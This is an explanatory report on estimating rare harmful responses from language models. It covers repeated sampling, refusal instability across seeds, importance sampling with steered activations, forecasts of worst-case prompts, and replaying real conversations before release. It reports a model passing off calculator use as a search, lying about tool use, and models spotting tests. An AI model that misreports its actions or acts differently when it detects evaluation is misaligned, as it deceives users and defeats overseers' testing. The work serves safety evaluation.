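The last column gives the rate of harmful responses at which there would be a 5% chance that every sample is harmless. This rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so 100 harmless responses are enough to rule out a rate of 10%, but not 2%.

Someone who wants a harmful response can keep asking. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one in 20 attempts is 64%.

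### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests produced responses with different labels.

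Some of these changes were minor. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 25% to 11%. The changes were concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The model's responses seem to vary mainly where it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

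Some of the variation came from the judge. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote exactly the same response with all five seeds for 154 requests, but the judge's labels differed for nine of those requests.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, because for Llama 3.1 8B the most common label among three samples matched the most common label among all 20 about 95% of the time. Taking the most common label is a good way to find a model's usual response, but it can't detect rare failures. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, three samples will all be refusals 86% of the time, and the most common label will be "refusal" even with all 20.

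In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each, without using any tricks to get around the models' safety training.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, greedy decoding | At least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
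| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in a single test, but not after thousands of samples.

Even rare mistakes by the judge matter at this scale. If it wrongly labelled one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful response even if the model never produced any. The judge was evidently more reliable than that on Olmo 3, since for 82% of requests to that model, it labelled no response as harmful. The figures for the other models could still include false alarms.

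### Estimating rare rates from fewer samples

Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the change. Each harmful response counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

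The chain rule gives both probabilities.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, and the altered model gives the same response once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 50 harmful responses, each with a weight of 0.001. Their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. A set of 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

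The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues tested it on models that don't write out reasoning. They compared it with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so they couldn't directly check estimates far below one in 10,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a related method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It samples only from the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shifts the sampling effort towards partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

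An accurate harm rate for one request may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without instructing it to get around the safety training. Qwen2.5 7B had an estimated harm rate of 0.02% when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The rate was 45% for the worst rewording, about how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread".

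### Forecasting failures across many prompts

A developer also needs to know the highest failure rate among requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a small set of test prompts. They measure the probability p of a harmful response to each prompt and track how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. They find that −log p for the worst prompt falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts.

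Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁸ probability of failure and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹. The test set contained no prompt that was likely to fail, but by this forecast a larger set probably would.

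Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful response.

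The same approach can forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all the prompts, which may be high even if no single prompt is dangerous.

These forecasts assume that the test prompts and real users' prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users ask different kinds of questions or when attackers adapt to the model.

### From test prompts to real use

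OpenAI has tried to make test prompts more like real use by replaying conversations from an earlier model. The new model receives each conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next response. A grader looks for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the predicted rates of these behaviours with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models.

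The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in only 7. But over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

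Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on cases where a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. A test with realistic prompts can therefore still give the wrong rate if the rest of the system is not realistic.

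Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the tasks in traditional benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Repeating such a benchmark would give a more precise score, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

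Even replaying real conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A million samples would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million, so developers still have to search for the most serious failures deliberately.
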